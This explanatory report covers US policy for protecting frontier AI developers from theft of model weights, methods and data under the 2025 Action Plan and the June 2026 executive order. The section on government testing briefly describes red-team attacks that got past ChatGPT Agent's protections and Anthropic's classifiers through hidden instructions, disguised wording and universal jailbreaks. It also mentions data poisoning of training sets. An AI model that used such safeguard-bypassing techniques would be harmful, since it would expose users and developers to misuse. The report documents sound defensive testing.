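# Protecting AI Companies from Espionage and Insider Threats under the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

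## Why AI companies are espionage targets, and what the Action Plan is

The White House published its AI policy plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on July 23, 2025. Much of it deals with deregulation, energy and exports. A smaller part, on security, recommends that federal agencies help leading AI companies guard their technology against hackers, insiders and other threats, that they promote AI systems built from the start to resist attack, and that they write standards for high-security data centers where the military and the intelligence agencies can run AI.

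The targets are the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Foreign governments have reason to want what these firms own, yet the firms make their money by selling access to it on an enormous scale. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that many of these firms are also relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

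### What a spy could take

The most obvious target is the model itself. Training an AI model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are what the developer gets for its money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, describes them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities" of a model. They are stored in files that can be copied, and a thief with the weights and enough chips to run them immediately has a working frontier model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, adds that the thief can also retrain the model for new purposes without paying for any of the research behind it.

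The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and that they would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that keeps a company careful. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only somewhat reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a company that discovered one might keep quiet.

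Training methods are also worth stealing because they can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. These methods include better model designs and cleverer ways of filtering training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. A rival who stole a full year of such progress could in principle train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power, which matters a great deal to a country short of advanced chips.

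RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Someone who stole it before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, whereas a good method can save years of research and carry over to later models. However, the thief needs chips, data and capable engineers to use a method, and some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks.

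Unreleased models have added value to spies because outsiders cannot test them. Lohn's example from April 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that the company had not opened to the public. A foreign government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. Anthropic also held a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which would be useful to any spy agency even without the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) likewise treats internal models as high-value targets for theft by insiders, perhaps working with a foreign government. According to the report, though, an internal model is probably no easier for an outsider to steal than a public one.

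AI companies also hold sensitive data from their customers. Lohn observes that even major US companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to an American AI provider. Their caution suggests how sensitive the data that other customers do send may be. People tell AI systems things they might otherwise tell only a therapist or a spouse, and a spy could use a record of those conversations for blackmail. Businesses are also writing down their working knowledge in forms that AI agents can read, which hackers can read too.

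Some of the most valuable knowledge at AI companies is never written down. Lohn compares AI to the machines that print advanced chips. Stolen blueprints for such a machine are of limited use, because keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Training a frontier model involves similar tacit skill. The way to get that skill is to get the people who have it, and Lohn describes China using both inducements, such as its Thousand Talents recruitment program, and coercion.

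### Four routes of theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques for obtaining a developer's secrets, from using exposed passwords to staging armed break-ins. Knowing four routes is enough for most purposes.

Hacking is the most familiar way to steal from an AI company. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a password in code that the company posts online. An intruder finds it, logs in as the engineer and copies whatever the engineer can access. Experts consulted by RAND thought that even the weakest attacker in its scheme, roughly one person with several days and $1,000, could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The strongest attacker in the scheme is a state that puts the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation over several years. A company that is safe from the weakest attacker can still be helpless against the strongest.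 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, others have made no public commitment, and research suggests that AI data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers.

An insider threat is anyone with authorized access who steals, leaks or sabotages, whether by choice, under pressure or because someone has deceived them. For example, a researcher might take money from a foreign company to photograph internal notes on how a model was trained. Participants in RAND's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning the recruitment and manipulation of people, as their top concern. They worried about bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates, and also about employees who mean no harm but talk too freely at conferences. These risks matter because important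 ideas can be small enough to pass on in conversation. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Attackers using the supplier route compromise something the developer buys or borrows. AI companies build on free software that outsiders maintain, so an attacker can slip malicious code into a popular package and wait for the company's engineers to install it. RAND's experts thought attackers at nearly every level could do this. Tampering with hardware is harder for small groups, but a state that hosts the factories is better placed to do it. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, cited an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI on Chinese parts that could give attackers back-door access to AI data centers and openings for sabotage. The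 essay described the leading labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" in August 2025, before the Action Plan could have had much effect.

In distillation, a company opens accounts with an American AI service, asks a great many questions and trains its own weaker model on the answers. This gives it part of the original model's capability without breaking in or obtaining the weights. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether existing US law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbids the practice, which sets distillation apart from the other three routes.

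### The plan's legal status

President Trump commissioned the plan in his first week back in office, through Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order, dated January 23, 2025, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to produce an action plan for achieving it. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names the plan's three authors: Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

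The Action Plan is weaker than an executive order, which federal agencies must follow within existing law and funding. Its introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), describes the contents as "policy recommendations". The law firm McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes the plan as nonbinding and binding executive orders as likely to follow. The plan therefore doesn't require companies to do anything, and an agency that neglects one of its recommendations breaks no law. It also gives agencies no new powers or money, since only Congress can legislate and appropriate funds. The president issued firmer instructions in June 2026, signing Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security and the memorandum NSPM-11 on AI in the military and intelligence agencies.

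The plan's case for government help rests on companies needing information that they cannot buy. Janet Egan, a researcher commenting for CNAS, argued that private firms lack the threat intelligence and national security knowledge to respond in proportion to a sophisticated state. An AI company may know that someone tried to enter its network, but it is much less likely to know that a foreign intelligence service has made it a priority, or which of its suppliers that service has already compromised. Egan welcomed the plan's offer of collaboration but thought that mandatory requirements might prove necessary in the longer term. She also wanted the help to reach data center owners, which are often separate companies.

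### What each agency can do

The recommendation on protecting AI companies, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), assigns the work to the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, a small Commerce Department center called CAISI, and other suitable members of the intelligence community. These bodies have very different powers over private companies.

The Defense Department, which the administration's documents have called the Department of War since September 2025, can set security terms in its contracts, and contractors that handle classified information must also run an insider threat program. This gives the department leverage over how companies protect government information and government work. But the terms do not ordinarily cover a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers, even if the company also has a defense contract.

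The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it may learn of an operation against an AI company before the company does. It has no general authority over how private firms secure themselves, but it can warn and advise them. Lohn identifies two of its offices, the AI Security Center and the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, as places where companies and the government can exchange information about threats.

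Homeland Security acts mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly offers private companies guidance and warnings. Lohn suggests that it might be able to direct AI providers to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches, as the Transportation Security Administration has done with pipelines and railways. That agency acts under a transport security law, though, so CISA would need its own legal basis, as well as more staff. In April 2026, Lohn described CISA as understaffed after layoffs, uncertain of its leadership and hampered by repeated government shutdowns.

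The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and writes technical guidance. It is not a regulator, so it depends on companies' cooperation. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and reports their findings. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) lists the president, the cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces as the audience for that work. The director can steer attention and resources toward threats to AI companies but cannot tell those companies what to do.

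The FBI is mainly responsible for investigation. It leads efforts to catch foreign spies inside the United States and investigates the theft of trade secrets, which the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made a federal crime. Agents can interview employees and, with a court's approval, search homes and devices. The plan's recommendation does not name the FBI, but its wording covers the bureau's intelligence arm, which is part of the intelligence community. The FBI usually needs a suspicion to work from, so in a case of copied files or a private conversation, the company often has to notice something first.

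### Who is targeting the companies

Nearly every public warning of 2025 and 2026 concerns China, but the official ones differ in how much they allege. In its annual threat assessment, issued in March, ODNI (2026) calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI and says it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. That aim gives China a motive to steal from AI companies, but ODNI does not accuse China of doing so in the assessment's section on AI.

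The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI was far more specific, accusing China-based companies of distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dates the activity to late 2024 onward. In November, The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reported a broader US intelligence warning that China was mobilizing its government, private firms and citizens to obtain AI and chip technology through hacking and honey traps, in which an agent uses romance or sex to gain access to a target.

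Lohn accepts that China is actively acquiring American AI technology but thinks its motives are mixed. In Lohn's view, American firms are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while China is trying to spread cheap, adequate ones as widely as possible. Beijing blocks American AI services at home, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale to it. If Lohn is right, an efficient training method or a steady supply of model answers to copy may be about as useful to Chinese developers as the newest weights, and a policy that protects only the weights would miss much of the problem.

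Outside experts mostly argue that the companies cannot manage alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI as the most important priority. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring Irregular business, though the deterrence strategy is a job for governments. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute puts more of the responsibility on the companies. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), a radio program from December, she says that AI companies handle technology key to defense without the security and oversight one would expect of a defense contractor.

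Former officials made a similar complaint about the government at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said that if you are China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies inside American firms. Defense One also noted that recent executive orders on quantum computing had directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect that research from foreign spying. The White House had also told national security agencies to help protect AI, but it had set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework.

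## What the Action Plan told agencies to do

Only one recommendation in the 28-page Action Plan is directly about protecting AI companies from spies. It appears under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". In the text archived by AGORA, the White House first says it is essential for the government to deal with threats to the country's AI companies, talent, intellectual property and systems. It then recommends that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and suitable intelligence agencies work with leading American developers to help private companies protect their AI from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

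Three other clauses deal with the security of AI, and it is easy to take them for parts of the same effort. The four clauses contain eight actions:

| Clause | Action | Lead agencies | Expected product | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI innovations | Help leading developers guard against hackers, insiders and other threats | Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI, other intelligence agencies | None named | None |
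| Secure-by-design AI | Keep refining the Defense Department's guides to responsible and generative AI | Defense Department, with NIST and the Director of National Intelligence | Revised frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits | None |
| Secure-by-design AI | Publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence, consulting the Defense Department and CAISI | The standard | None |
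| High-security data centers | Create technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense Department, intelligence community, National Security Council, NIST (including CAISI) | The standards | None |
| High-security data centers | Get agencies to make more use of classified computing for AI | None named | None named | None |
| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | The center | None |
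| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Advise private companies on AI-specific weaknesses and threats | Homeland Security | Guidance, kept up to date | None |
| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Pass on AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies | None named | None named, but agencies should use existing channels | None |

The data center clause protects the government's own use of AI. Its premise is that agencies will probably run AI on some of their most secret data, so the buildings where they do it must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a much higher standard than any of the other three clauses sets. The clause covers only data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies, so a commercial site where a developer trains its next model and keeps the weights falls outside it unless the site also does that government work.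 The heading is also more ambitious than the two actions under it, since it begins with "Build" but neither action calls for building anything.

The secure-by-design clause is narrower than its name suggests. It covers malicious input to AI systems that the government relies on, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in the data used to train a model. For example, if an intelligence agency used AI to sort satellite photographs, an adversary who had tampered with the training pictures might teach the system to overlook a certain kind of missile launcher. That would be a serious attack, but it wouldn't involve theft from an AI company. Both actions in the clause produce documents for defense and intelligence agencies.

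The third of these clauses is for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water systems. Many of them have little money for security. The White House wanted them to defend themselves with AI, but recognized that attackers could target the AI too. An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, lets organizations warn each other about attacks. Existing ISACs each serve a single sector, such as banking, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first not tied to a particular sector.

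AI developers might well benefit from such a center, but the government doesn't count AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) said that data centers still lacked the designation too, which left no federal agency responsible for studying new risks to them and coordinating with the industry.

### What the wording leaves out

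The plan comes closest to setting a deadline in its introduction, which CNAS reprinted and which describes the contents as policy goals "for near-term execution". The administration did set dates for other parts of its AI policy. The law firm Steptoe noted that an executive order Trump issued with the plan gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting American AI.

The agencies also had to find their own money and staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST was losing talented AI and security researchers, and that layoffs at CISA could make it harder to run something like an AI-ISAC. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan, but noted that the center's survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier and that no law established it.

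The lack of a named product matters even more for anyone tracking progress. If the Director of National Intelligence publishes a standard on AI assurance, people can see that it exists, but an instruction to "collaborate" is much harder to check. A single meeting between officials and a company would arguably satisfy the clause, and so would a permanent classified warning system that the public might never hear about.

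The clause also doesn't put any one agency in charge. It lists three bodies as leaders and adds an unspecified number of intelligence agencies. It doesn't name the NSA, and it covers the FBI only as a member of the intelligence community, which is odd for a clause that mentions insider threats. In response to the plan, Christopher Covino of IAPS wanted the roles of agencies like CISA and the NSA spelled out.

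The White House set no minimum level of security and recommended no duties for companies. The plan could not bind companies by itself, but it did recommend binding conditions in other areas. It called for every institution with federal research funding to be required to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for this to be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommended that agencies contract only with frontier language model developers who keep their models free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan has no similar condition on protecting model weights, though one would have been easy to write.

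### What companies and think tanks had asked for

In February 2025, the White House science office asked the public for ideas for the plan. According to the online journal Just Security, companies, universities, civil society groups and media organizations responded before the March 15 deadline. Several submissions dealt with the security of AI companies, and they were much more specific than the clause that ended up in the plan.

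Anthropic (2025) linked model theft to export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power Chinese companies have for AI. A stolen model is in effect the finished product of such computing power, so Anthropic argued that a single theft could seriously damage the whole system of controls. It wanted the government to "substantially enhance" security at the leading labs and listed eight measures for doing so.

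Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a partnership with the Commerce Department that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about new capabilities and risks. In return, companies would get classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage, an easier path to government contracts, and relief from state AI laws. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already proposed that year.

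The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank on innovation policy, did not expect AI companies to protect themselves well enough voluntarily. IFP (2025) described this as a market failure, because a company that spends enough time and money to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind one that doesn't. IFP proposed that the government set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build enormous data centers with federal help on permits, equipment and power plants. In exchange, the companies would have to meet security requirements strong enough to hold off foreign states.

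In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, CNAS researchers Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) also recommended that the government work with the private sector to raise security requirements for AI labs and data centers.

The Action Plan matched Anthropic's submission most closely on US intelligence gathering. Anthropic had asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority, and the plan calls for collecting and distributing intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects. That may help officials understand a rival's progress, but it is different from warning an American company that someone is trying to bribe its staff.

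Anthropic had asked for classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies for sharing such warnings, modeled on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). The plan included an ISAC, but it was meant for critical infrastructure. Agencies could still create a classified channel for AI developers under the plan's general instruction to collaborate.

Agencies would then run into the problem of security clearances, on which the plan includes no action. An official who learns that a foreign intelligence service has compromised a company's supplier generally cannot give the classified details to a security chief who has no clearance. Anthropic wanted faster clearances for people in the industry to allow this sort of collaboration. OpenAI asked for faster facility clearances, which a company needs for classified work and which could take a year or longer.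 Lehane wanted them sooner so that OpenAI could build custom models for national security agencies. These clearances would not in themselves have made OpenAI's commercial models harder to steal.

Anthropic had asked for NIST to write cyber and physical security standards for the clusters of chips that train and run AI, whoever owned them. The White House took up the idea of security standards but applied it to data centers that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. (NIST later drafted broader guidance on AI data centers and was taking comments on it until September 25, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.) The plan also left out Anthropic's request for standards on confidential computing, a technique that keeps model weights encrypted even while chips are using them.

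New standards were needed because existing ones fit AI badly. IFP suggested starting from current rules, such as the strictest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, but conceded that these would not fully protect AI infrastructure from the best attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies gaps in existing standards, including that they do not define model weights or training runs as critical data and that there is no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights. Labs must therefore either treat their sites like ordinary data centers or make up their own rules.

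IFP proposed that the Defense Department learn by building a pilot data center that would meet Security Level 4 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. A site at that level can withstand routine attacks by the world's most capable hackers. IFP wrote in March 2025 that no AI training data center had reached it. The plan includes no pilot, although the White House wanted resistance to the "most determined" states, which sounds, if anything, more demanding than Level 4.

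The plan also did not adopt any of the proposals for getting companies to spend more on security. Anthropic had suggested rewarding better security through the government's purchasing rules, and IFP through permits. The plan offers data center builders faster permits and access to federal land, but the security condition in that passage is about keeping adversary countries' hardware and software out of the infrastructure. That would help against sabotage through suppliers but does little about a hacked password or a corrupt employee. The plan also did not adopt OpenAI's proposed trade, which involved overriding state laws and would take an act of Congress. Instead, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding.

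Anthropic was pleased with the plan overall. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the recommendations reflect the company's submission, and welcomes the plan's emphasis on security coordination. The claim about its submission is fair for the sections on energy and the government's use of AI, but less so for lab security, where most of Anthropic's eight measures are missing. The company's complaints were about other things, mainly the lack of transparency rules for developers and the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Several organizations had made overlapping requests, so it's hard to credit any part of the plan to one submission.

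### First reactions and the voluntary approach

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works with AI labs on security, saw the gap between the first clause and the data center clause. Two days after the plan came out, IST (2025) welcomed the call for high-security standards for military and intelligence data centers, and added that "private sector frontier AI labs also need such protections". It considered most of those labs unprepared for the world's most capable state attackers. The criticism seems right, because even if the military's copy of a model is well protected, a spy can steal the original from the company that made it.

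IST also saw a conflict between protecting American AI and the plan's encouragement of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House let developers decide whether to release their models openly. IST accepted that today's models might not need strict containment, but it wanted a serious discussion of the limits of openness because openly releasing more powerful models could undermine the effort to restrict Chinese labs' access to American AI.

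Even so, IST did not want the government to force security on the labs. *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), its March submission, argues for a voluntary approach. Very strong security slows researchers down because they cannot freely share ideas and code. A lab might reasonably decide that this slowdown is too great today and change its mind once its models are good enough to automate AI research, which IST thought could happen within a year or two. At that point, even small acts of hidden sabotage could compound into a major setback. But a highly secure data center cannot be built quickly, so the design work has to start well before anyone is sure of needing it.

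IST therefore proposed that the government help the labs prepare for Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, while leaving each lab to decide whether to adopt it. The aim was that a lab could make the switch within one to three months of deciding to. IST was already running an industry task force on the technical plans. IST also suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law so that competing labs could solve shared security problems together.

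This partly answers IFP's objection, because shared designs would make security cheaper and so less of a handicap in a race. But the first lab to switch would still slow itself down while its rivals did not, and IST's proposal offered no solution beyond the hope that the benefits would by then clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Voluntary cooperation looks much more promising for threat warnings, which place little burden on the companies receiving them, than for measures that hinder research.

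The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, published before the plan, took a middle position. It favored detailed voluntary guidelines, which it compared to the federal manual on handling dangerous microbes in laboratories. It also called for the president to make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for helping it. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) had called for the same designation, with Homeland Security as the responsible agency. The designation would have given AI companies an obvious agency to turn to without imposing any security rules on them. The White House adopted the voluntary part of this approach but left out the single responsible agency, along with the antitrust exemptions and the help toward Level 5 that IST had wanted.

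After the plan came out, most specialists accepted the goal and asked how agencies would carry it out. Covino of IAPS wanted a federal program for sharing information about threats, specialized teams to test companies' defenses with simulated attacks, and a quicker way to declassify useful intelligence. A colleague, Bill Anderson-Samways, argued that contractors building the high-security data centers should have to vet and monitor all their personnel. He also wanted contractors to use those data centers when they train or adjust models for the military, since a state could attack a model at that stage too.

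Steptoe linked the company clause to recent criminal charges over the alleged theft of AI secrets from American firms. It expected binding new rules mainly on exports and on foreign components in data centers, and thought most of the plan's safety measures would remain guidance, standards and voluntary tests.

Jenny Marron, also of IAPS, asked whether the plan's security sections would get executive orders, since the three that Trump signed with the plan were all about promoting and speeding up American AI. Budgets and staff were shrinking across the government, so she thought agencies would have to make trade-offs, and she worried that security might lose out without a firmer instruction. Trump signed an executive order on AI security in June 2026, more than ten months after the plan.

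## Government security testing of company models

On September 25, 2025, CAISI, the small Commerce Department center that tests AI models, announced that it was already doing some of what the Action Plan called for. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the center's recent security work with the two companies as a task that Trump gave it through the plan.

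Some of this was existing work under a new name, since CAISI said it had already been helping developers with security for a year. The announcement mentions hackers but not insiders, although the plan's clause lists both.

### The 2025 tests

For more than a year, CAISI had been measuring what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as hacking and biology. In July 2025, according to OpenAI, the two organizations began looking for ways to attack a product itself, ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses. brainai-pro.pages.dev's summary of OpenAI's account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), reports that CAISI's test attack got past the product's protections about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

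An agent like this may have access to its user's email or work files, so anyone who takes control of it might reach them too. Finding the flaws before a hacker did was therefore a small contribution to the plan's goal.

The tests at Anthropic were about misuse. Anthropic protects its Claude models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, attacked several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got around the filters with hidden instructions, disguised wording and "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic improved the filters and changed parts of the system's design in response.

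The British institute also worked with OpenAI between May and August 2025, testing whether users could get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and test models without guardrails.

### CAISI's agreements and its loss of standing

CAISI's formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the parties later updated them. On May 5, 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model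 itself can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

Meta was notably absent, and in late June the White House was still pressing it to submit its models, Hale (2026) reported in the TechRadar article *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

The May announcement described CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, but the center's position was already shaky. In April the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it, then replaced him within days. A department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns, partly because of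 its hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

The center also became less visible. In May, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center keep publishing. He pointed out that CAISI had exposed serious security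 weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that this had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

By the autumn, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center's work continued, however, and in October the company Scale published the first test from their partnership, which covers the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

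Funding was a problem throughout. Congress had set aside $10 million for CAISI in its previous budget, according to an April letter from U.S. House members (2026). NIST wanted to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

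### How Mythos led to the June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own. The company gave about 50 organizations early access so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. This raised urgent questions for the government, such as who should receive such a model first and whether officials should see it before anyone else. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces Trump's June executive order directly to Mythos.

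According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. BGR describes the final version as scaled back. A May draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order allows 30. The news digest youraireference.pages.dev (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the White House dropped the longer period because it feared weakening American companies against China.

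An editor's note to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) on the legal site Lawfare calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on May 22. That may be compatible with BGR's description, because replacing 90 days with 30 changes very few words, even though two months is a long time for a company competing with others.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, three days before the memorandum NSPM-11. The order's opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the later sections do little about that. Section 2 is mainly about defending government networks and critical infrastructure, and includes a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 4 requires the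 attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. No section assigns an agency to protect an AI company's own network or staff.

Section 3 deals with the companies' most powerful models. Suppose a developer is close to finishing a model that is unusually good at hacking. The process would go like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA maintain a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of a model's hacking ability. They also set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They must consult NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.
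2. The developer can ask whether its model is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can let the government use it for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The government's turn therefore comes before even a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer still.
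4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. A power company might be one, since it could use the model to find flaws in its own systems.

The developer can decline any of this. The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, permit or "preclearance" for new models. But that statement covers only that section, and another clause in the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

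The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a publicly available Anthropic model. On June 12 the department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone.

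Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fable 5 came back on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organizations.

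OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress made a similar case in August, though it accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. The order itself doesn't require licensing or preapproval, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product for nineteen days may not feel free to refuse a request.

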